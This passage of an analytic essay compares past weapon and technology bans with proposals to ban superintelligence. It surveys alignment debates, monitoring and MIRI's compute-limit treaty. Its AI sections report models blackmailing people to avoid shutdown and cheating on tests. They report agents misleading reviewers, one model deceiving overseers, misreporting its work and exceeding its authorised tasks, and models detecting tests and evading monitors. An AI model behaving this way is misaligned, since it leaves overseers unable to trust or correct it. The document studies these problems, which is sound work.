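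In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), the law professor Sean Watts attributes this outcome largely to the weapons' usefulness. Burning fuel gets into trenches and bunkers that other weapons can't easily reach, and the fire can spread further if the defences are flammable. Governments did not ban napalm, even though its victims were visible, it had no technical fix and they had given it plenty of attention.

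Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. The nearest thing to a fix was the "clean" bomb, which would produce little radioactive fallout. In 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence told President Eisenhower that they could develop one if testing continued, which was an argument against a test ban. Less fallout would not have protected people within reach of the blast and heat. The governments of 122 countries voted in 2017 for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely. More than 70 countries have joined, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has. Watts wrote before that treaty, but his observation still applies that not even the prospect of human annihilation has persuaded the nuclear powers to accept a specific legal limit on using these weapons.

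In one older case, the hope of a technical fix weakened a ban. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to stop dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years, because they expected someone to invent a more accurate, steerable balloon. They extended the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had accepted it in 1899, did not ratify the new version. In 1911, an Italian airman dropped bombs from a plane over Libya. Bombers in the Second World War still couldn't reliably tell military targets from homes. Air forces wanted the weapon whether or not it was accurate, so the ban collapsed decades before accurate bombing was possible.

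### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human command. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics mainly object that these weapons can't reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones because of technical limits in computer systems. The obvious reply is to build better computers. Supporters even say that machines may eventually spare more civilians than frightened soldiers do.

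Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn campaigners that if their only objection is that a machine can't recognise a civilian, the machine becomes acceptable once it can. They would rather put human dignity first and argue that it is wrong to leave a decision about someone's life to a machine, an objection that would still apply if the software improved. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, by contrast, draws on the 1996 mine protocol to argue for regulation, on the grounds that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with limits on use than with a ban.

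The CCW's members have discussed these weapons since 2014. Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The conference decides by consensus, so the proposal failed.

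On 21 November the members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and, Anews reports, pointed to a UN committee resolution from the month before in which 163 states called for negotiations. Activists quoted in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker language.

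Governments that are developing autonomous weapons would probably have resisted a ban even without the promise of better software, as they did with nuclear weapons. The promise gives them a respectable argument, and it may matter more to undecided governments. As long as the same countries both want the weapons and expect them to improve, we can't tell how much each reason contributes to their opposition.

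### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. Proteins, for instance, are made of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 scientists who study the problem thought it would take at least a decade.

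Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that a mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria, might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. Some of the 38 scientists had been working towards mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed that doing so would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

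The scientists had considered a technical fix. Biologists can make a bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, so that it starves if it escapes. They did not think this was enough, because the safeguard might fail and someone could deliberately build a version without it. They also noted that most of the expected benefits, such as drugs that the body breaks down slowly, come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living cell.

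Here, unlike with landmines or cluster munitions, the lack of a fix was part of the case for restraint from the start. But the possible scale of the harm was probably the more important reason for the attention. Many laboratory techniques have imperfect safeguards, and scientists don't usually call for a worldwide end to them.

### The cases compared

The ratings of value below are rough judgments about what the users of each technology thought it was worth at the time.

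| Technology | Fix on offer | Who believed in it | Value to users | Visible victims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines | Self-destruct timer and battery | United States and some other military powers | Medium, disputed | Many | Banned by most countries, but not by the largest military powers |
| Blinding lasers | Goggles, or lasers that only dazzle | Some American officers | Low | Few | Use and transfer banned, with major powers included |
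| Reproductive cloning | Better methods, not yet available | Would-be cloners | Low | None | Many national bans and a European treaty, but no worldwide one |
| Cluster munitions | Self-destruct fuses; fewer, target-seeking submunitions | Israel, and Britain until 2008 | Medium to high | Many | Banned by over 100 countries, with some designs exempt |
| Incendiary weapons | None | Nobody | High | Many | Limits on use |
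| Nuclear weapons | "Clean" bombs | Some weapons scientists in the 1950s | Very high | Many | Ban that no nuclear power has joined |
| Autonomous weapons | Better target recognition | Some governments and lawyers | High | Few | Talks until 2028, no binding rules |
| Mirror bacteria | Laboratory-only nutrients | Few of the scientists involved | Low so far | None | Scientists' call for restraint, no treaty |

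This count leaves out mirror bacteria, where it is too early to know the result, and treats nuclear weapons as not banned, since no country has given any up because of the 2017 treaty. Four of the remaining technologies had no fix that many people believed in, and two of those are banned. Three had a fix with serious support, and two of those are also banned. There are too few cases to draw statistical conclusions, but the counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that technologies get banned because nobody can fix them.

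### Other explanations

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) that international campaigns work best when an issue involves bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short causal chain shows who is responsible. The chain from an aircraft dropping napalm to a burned child is very short. Their theory helps to explain why napalm, landmines and cluster munitions received so much attention, but it predicts bans poorly. Two of the four technologies in the table with many victims are banned, as are two of the three with few or none, again leaving out mirror bacteria. People can also imagine a bodily harm before it happens, which may be why campaigners against blinding lasers succeeded with so few victims.

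Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, asks in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* why some issues attract global attention while others don't. She attributes much of the difference to a few leading organisations, which other groups and governments watch when deciding which issues to take up. For weapons, these are mainly Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross. Academics had formed a committee against autonomous weapons in 2009, but governments paid little attention until Human Rights Watch published a report in 2012 and helped launch a campaign the next year. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, described the report as a sign that the organisation meant to lead a broad coalition. By contrast, the leading organisations largely neglected depleted uranium ammunition, and governments have never negotiated a treaty on it.

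This explains the timing of the debate on autonomous weapons better than the lack of a technical fix does, since computers were no worse at recognising civilians in 2012 than before. But leading organisations also choose issues they think they can win, so their support may be a sign of good prospects as well as a cause. Their support doesn't guarantee a ban either, since both organisations have backed the campaigns against cluster munitions and autonomous weapons, and only the first has led to a treaty ban. Cloning didn't need their support, as governments reacted within days to the news of Dolly the sheep.

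Rosert and Sauer put more weight on how and where campaigners argue. They compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against lasers and mines, and think it copied them too closely. Mines and blinding lasers were recognisable devices that caused distinctive injuries, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon without changing how the wounds look. Besides the argument from dignity, they recommend asking for a rule requiring human control and challenging the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus.

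The choice of forum mattered for mines and cluster munitions, because supporters of a ban won only after they left the CCW. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have stayed in the CCW through several conferences. Leaving would probably get them a treaty, since around 100 countries want one, but the countries building the weapons would not sign it, just as Russia and the United States did not join the mine ban treaty negotiated through the Ottawa process.

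Watts lists six traits of a weapon that affect whether governments will accept limits on it, and thinks effectiveness may be the most important. Governments have rarely given up a weapon that works well. The other traits are how new the weapon is, how widely armies have adopted it, whether doctors can treat its wounds, how far it would upset the balance of power, and how notorious it is. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the list to those weapons and predicted that a treaty with meaningful support was unlikely in the immediate future, which has held true in the ten years since.

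Rebecca Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) combined his list with her own to get 12 conditions that favour a successful ban. She was answering Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presented the laser protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons. By her count, only one of the 12, an active civil society campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

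The lack of a technical fix isn't on her list, but two of the conditions are similar. A weapon is easier to ban if it is inherently indiscriminate, or if it causes needless suffering, judged by what doctors can treat. Napalm counts against the second condition because it is still legal, even though severe burns are very hard to treat in a field hospital.

Another of Crootof's conditions is that users have a different way to do the same job. This is almost the reverse of the idea that bans follow from a lack of technical options. A substitute lets people give up a device that a fix would let them keep. An army without blinding lasers can use dazzlers or bullets, and one without victim-operated mines can have a soldier fire the charge. An infertile couple can use donated sperm or eggs. In 1980 the CCW's members also agreed to ban weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect, such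 as plastic ones. Manufacturers could have fixed that by using metal, which works just as well, so armies had no reason to object. By contrast, nuclear powers see no substitute for nuclear weapons.

Of the columns in the table, value matches the outcomes most closely. Governments banned the two low-value technologies that have been around long enough to judge. They also banned the two medium-value ones, but the countries that relied on those most did not join. They did not effectively ban any of the three most valuable technologies.

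This should not settle the matter, because people tend to describe a weapon as useless once it is illegal. Watts suspects that even chemical weapons were banned partly because they performed poorly, but that is easier to say now than it was in 1918. The evidence is strongest where someone doubted a weapon's usefulness before the ban, as the Pentagon official Jan Lodal did when he described the lack of military need for blinding lasers. A list of 12 conditions can also fit almost any handful of cases. Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than the weapon itself, and that patient campaigning made landmines easier to ban despite their wide use.

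### When a missing fix makes a difference

The lack of a technical fix is neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban. Governments banned weapons with undetectable fragments even though making the fragments detectable was trivial, and they banned self-destructing mines that the United States considered safe enough. Napalm and nuclear weapons have no fix, but the armies that want them still have them.

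The lack of a technical fix can help explain a ban, and cluster munitions are the best example. Britain wanted to keep the M85 but could manage without it, and its case for an exemption rested on a claimed failure rate that anyone could check on the ground in Lebanon. When the actual rate turned out to be about ten times higher, the main alternative to a broad ban lost much of its credibility. If the M85 had worked as advertised, the treaty would probably have exempted it, since governments were willing to exempt other designs with good enough safeguards.

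The lack of a technical fix probably matters less for technologies that users value very little or very highly. Few people fought to keep blinding lasers or human reproductive cloning legal, so banning them did not depend on showing that a fix would fail. The nuclear powers would not disarm just because nobody can make a clean bomb. But when governments would like to keep a technology and could do without it, evidence that a promised fix doesn't work can determine how much a ban covers.

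## Is there a credible technical fix for superintelligence?

People who say that nobody can make superintelligence safe may mean that alignment is impossible in principle, that researchers could solve it but won't before somebody builds superintelligence, or that nobody could check whether a solution worked. These claims need different evidence, and people can believe one without believing the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, does not think alignment is impossible.

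### Is alignment impossible in principle?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the fullest case that safely controlling superintelligence is impossible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown that AI control is solvable. He asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He concludes that the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which will never be completely safe. He thinks this isn't enough when extinction is possible, because "there is no such thing as partial safety".

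One of the arguments uses self-reference. A machine can't follow an order to disobey, because following it would be obeying, so no machine can follow every possible order. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote, acknowledges that this kind of proof covers only degenerate cases and applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans. An employee can't follow that order either, but may still be reliable.

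Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argues that no one could predict every decision of a superintelligence, because a person who could would be able to make the same decisions. That person would then be as intelligent as the machine, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. This may rule out predicting every decision, but safety doesn't require that. People would need to know that a superintelligence will never do certain things. That is more like predicting that a chess champion will beat a beginner, which the beginner can do without predicting the champion's moves. The paper also acknowledges that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

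The most serious argument relies on Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. It says that no method can take any program whatsoever and always decide correctly whether the program will behave in a particular way. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose a checker can read any program and correctly label it "harmless" or "harmful".
2. Write a new program that runs the checker on its own code.
3. If the label is "harmless", the new program does something harmful. If the label is "harmful", it does nothing.
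4. Either label is wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

This proof requires the checker to judge every program, including one written to defeat it. An engineer can settle for a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects all others. It would reject the trick program, which would then do nothing, so its only error would be turning away one harmless program. Some engineers already work this way. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its code did what their specification required. They did this by keeping the code under 10,000 lines and designing it with the proof in mind. Yampolskiy concedes that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program, and leaves the other easier cases to future work.

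Rice's theorem therefore does not rule out a superintelligence designed to be checkable. It does mean developers can't build whatever they like and then rely on a universal checker, which is uncomfortably close to their present approach. They have no specification to check against, because nobody has defined "harm" precisely enough for a proof. They also can't work out a trained model's behaviour from its billions of numbers, and they can't test every input. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has 10^5,000 possible inputs that are 1,000 fragments long. A system that rewrote itself would also have to prove each new version safe. Nobody has a design that overcomes these obstacles, but the obstacles come from current methods, and the theorem doesn't make them permanent.

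Yampolskiy's point about partial safety is stronger. If a superintelligence had a one-in-a-billion chance of making a catastrophic mistake with each decision, and the mistakes were independent, it would have a 63% chance of making at least one in its first billion decisions. One reply is that people accept imperfect safety in everything else they build. Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, told the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt that the real world offers only "good enough" and "not good enough". Hunt reports this in *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion essay that treats Yampolskiy's work as proof that alignment has no solution. But Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which is a very pessimistic forecast but not a claim that control is logically impossible.

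### Will anyone solve it in time?

Yampolskiy quotes several older passages in which Yudkowsky disagrees with him. Yudkowsky wrote that "impossible" can mean either that something has been mathematically proven impossible or "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had only ever meant the second. He argued that calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every mind anyone could design, including human minds, some of which are kind. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would get around to solving it in time.

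Yudkowsky expanded this into a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that training rewards an AI for its behaviour but gives developers little control over what it ends up wanting. Evolution similarly favoured humans who ate energy-rich food, yet people now make calorie-free sweeteners because they like the taste. An AI with strange aims might do no damage while it is weak, but a superintelligence with the same aims would have reasons to take resources that people need and to stop them from interfering. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they could not learn from this one because it would kill everyone.

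The book's prediction is about superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", though its title sounds unconditional. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI report by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), quotes that phrase but makes the weaker claim that developers are "not on track" to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. It proposes an international halt until development is safe, which could take decades.

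Scher and colleagues' main evidence is that developers haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still get models to break their own rules, and models sometimes mislead users or find ways to score well on a task without doing it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view of alignment, but they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so their case for a halt holds even if alignment is merely uncertain.

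A claim about timing can also become false if researchers speed up or developers slow down, and there has been some evidence of both in 2026.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Leike now leads a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In January 2026 he argued in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous in early 2025, when several new models cheated on programming tests and most would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Over the following months, Anthropic and its competitors released better-behaved models. Fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated blackmail and similar behaviour in Claude.

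Leike wants people to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have good reason to trust. People could still read and understand its work, and it would help align its more capable successors. He doesn't expect people to align a superintelligence directly.

In August, Anthropic released a test of part of this plan. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten common problems:

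| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
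| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five copies of Claude worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model and wrote the method down before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes to train the model on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The copies weren't allowed to train on the benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and another copy of Claude read their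 code to enforce this.

The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the retraining closed. If a model behaved well in 40% of tests and retraining raised this to 70%, it closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so that agents couldn't do well while neglecting one benchmark. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

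The agents improved all ten behaviours, and Anthropic's summary says they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The humans covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

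The experiment closest to Leike's plan used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the result is little evidence of whether the approach would work between models much further apart. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the score on the same audit that produced the 65% figure.

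Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Others imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. The agents were easier to catch because they often wrote their intentions in their reasoning, which a more determined cheater might not do.

The word "well-characterized" in the title is an important restriction, because agents have nothing to work towards if nobody has a benchmark for a failure. The experiment also did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only after days of work, which would make each experiment slow. They raise the same timing problem as MIRI, even though their own results are encouraging.

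A reader commenting on Leike's essay argued that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake and then approve each other's work.

### OpenAI's two Astra models

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, it rated the model "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that it was better at staying within its authorised tasks. Transformer, an AI news site, pointed out that OpenAI's documents also describe Astra as much harder to monitor and remarkably aware of when somebody is testing it.

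On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing difficult work instead of giving up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles against staying within limits.

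Tests found deceptive behavior in GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI reportedly cancelled its release, which is good news in one respect. But the model came only weeks after one that OpenAI had praised for its alignment, so a new version isn't guaranteed to be better aligned than the last. OpenAI had yet to find the cause of the deception. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company will keep the same base model and train it further, so it evidently thinks it can fix the fault.

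Its chief scientist had already written in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 blog post, argues that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes.

### Could anyone check?

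In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Yampolskiy also argues that anything that checks a system needs its own checker, and so on without end. This rules out absolute certainty about AI, but also about mathematics and aircraft software, where people rely on a simple checker that many experts have examined.

The practical difficulties are more worrying. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations. He therefore thinks that being able to test alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI tests them mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. The company has tried not to reward or punish the content of the chain of thought, so that training doesn't directly teach the model to hide anything.

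Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that models can now often tell when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of every 1,000 real situations. Testers who run about 3,000 realistic tests have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, they need about 30,000 for the same chance. If it recognises all of them and behaves well, no number of tests will reveal the dangerous behaviour.

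Leike has some evidence that suspicion of being tested has so far had only a small effect on how well models behave. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and removed it. The resulting model was less aware of being tested and also behaved better. If the model had only been acting well for the testers, its behavior should have got worse.

But developers have already missed serious problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed and that appeared when staff used a long-running model internally. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that serious. When Anthropic later ran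 new monitoring software on the worst case, the monitor missed it because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. According to Anthropic, building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

### From present models to superintelligence

Experiments on today's models can disprove some older fears. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* notes that in 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values. Models trained on huge amounts of human writing now understand those values fairly well, though they may not act on them. Experiments also show that developers can reduce a known failure once they can measure it.

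They can't show what happens when people no longer understand a model's work. Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read what a model produces and judge it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Researchers can imitate this situation by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, a setup Anthropic had Claude study in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But people can still check that experiment's results, and they might not be able to check the work of a superintelligence.

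The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, finds too little evidence to determine whether or how the capabilities and tendencies of today's AI systems would lead to a loss of control. The lack of evidence is a problem for pessimists as well as optimists, because cheating by a current model on a programming test doesn't prove that a superintelligence would seize power.

Experts disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. That survey is older than all the models discussed here, and the more recent figures are individual opinions. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the risk of extinction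 from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with international coordination and a large investment in safety.

These people are estimating different events under different conditions, so averaging their answers makes no sense. Their numbers also don't measure whether alignment is solvable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks safe AI is possible but doubts that companies will achieve it without regulation, since they would have to make their systems millions of times safer.

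### Mines, lasers or cloning?

If alignment is impossible in principle, a permanent ban on superintelligence would make sense, because research could never remove the danger. Superintelligence would then resemble a blinding laser in that harm is inherent to the technology, although laser weapons were meant to blind and nobody wants a superintelligence that escapes control. GPT-6.1 Astra offers a closer parallel. The persistence that made it more useful may also have led it to exceed its limits, much as a laser that dazzles at one distance blinds at a shorter one. But OpenAI hopes to fix the problem through training, and a trade-off in one model is weak evidence that no design could avoid it.

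The claim about timing is much closer to the case against cloning. MIRI objects to building superintelligence now but would allow it once the danger is under control, much as the National Academies panel left room to reconsider cloning. Today's AI models, like the cloned animals the panel considered, let researchers collect evidence before anyone takes the real risk, although a monkey is probably a better guide to a human pregnancy than Claude is to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about learning to align a superintelligence by trying it, and the President's Council on Bioethics had a similar objection to the first human cloning experiments.

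If nobody can check whether alignment has worked, the closest comparisons are self-destructing mines and, even more so, the M85 bomblet, which failed far more often in Lebanon than tests had suggested. Alignment tests could mislead in the same way if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. People could at least count the unexploded bomblets in Lebanon afterwards, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what a misaligned superintelligence would do, nobody would survive to find out how wrong the alignment tests had been.

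## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and how would it be checked?

Superintelligence doesn't exist, so nobody can compare it with a legal definition the way a deminer can compare a mine with the one in the Ottawa Convention. The people most afraid of it want a ban to take effect before it is built, so the ban has to forbid something that comes earlier, such as a very large training run, a dangerous capability or a line of research. The proposals range from a single sentence to a draft treaty with its own inspectors.

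### A sentence and a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's proposal for an international halt, report that tens of thousands of people signed the statement, including researchers and public figures.

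The prohibition is a moratorium, because it could be lifted if superintelligence were proven safe and the public no longer objected. Both conditions would have to be met. The National Academies panel wanted much the same combination for cloning. The statement doesn't say who would judge whether the conditions had been met, and it includes no technical limit or system of checks. Leaving these out probably made it easier for people who disagree about them to sign.

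Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

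The department could inspect powerful models and order companies to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, modify it or disable it. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that some company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Their companies could lose permission to operate and forfeit intellectual property. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

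The bill is still in committee. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive this one when the new Congress meets in January. After the midterm elections, he called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass a ban, according to Common Dreams. President Trump would probably veto it, since he told the UN in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Some campaigners on AI risk also have reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

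### MIRI's limits

MIRI has published two versions of the most detailed plan. One is a report by Scher and colleagues, and the other is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both versions set nearly the same numerical limits, which MIRI presents as best guesses for experts to revise.

The main limit is on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The total for a language model is roughly six times the number of adjustable values in the model, times the number of text fragments it trains on. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable values and trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

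The draft treaty divides training runs as follows:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer's government reports the run in advance, and inspectors may monitor or stop it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

For a training run in the middle range, a new International Superintelligence Agency would receive all the training code and supervised access to the data. If the agency didn't reply within 30 days, the run could go ahead, though the agency could extend that deadline. It could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

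A second limit applies to computer chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared site that inspectors could enter. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can do about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision the treaty uses. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

The two limits are meant to work together, but the chip limit protects the main ban fairly well and the rule on further training rather poorly. A legal, unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed does about 8 × 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, it would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, 10^23 in about five months and 10^24 in four years. Its owner would therefore need years to break the main ban, but could exceed the limit on further training in under half a year without using a declared site.

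Both training limits are low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 took 38 times the limit. Anyone can already download these three models, but the agreement would forbid training equally capable ones by the same methods. Many companies don't publish enough information for others to estimate how much computation their most capable models took to train.

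Other laws and bills set higher compute thresholds and place fewer restrictions on the models above them. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A separate US bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would bring models above 10^26 FLOP under federal oversight.

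MIRI's plan would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control every computer that could run it as well as those that could train it.

### How do you define something that doesn't exist?

The If Anyone Builds It draft defines superintelligence as any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This describes what MIRI fears, but nobody could use it to decide whether a particular system is banned. The system would have to exist before anyone could assess it, and even then a test could only cover parts of such a plan.

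The draft avoids the problem by presuming that a developer who breaks the training limits without permission aimed to create superintelligence. An inspector would have to prove how much computing the developer used, but not what the model could do or what anyone intended. Some drug laws similarly presume that a person caught with more than a certain weight of a drug meant to sell it.

Sanders and Casar's definition depends more on what an AI can do, and it has changed. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they later unveiled covered an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also covered systems able to disempower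 humanity.

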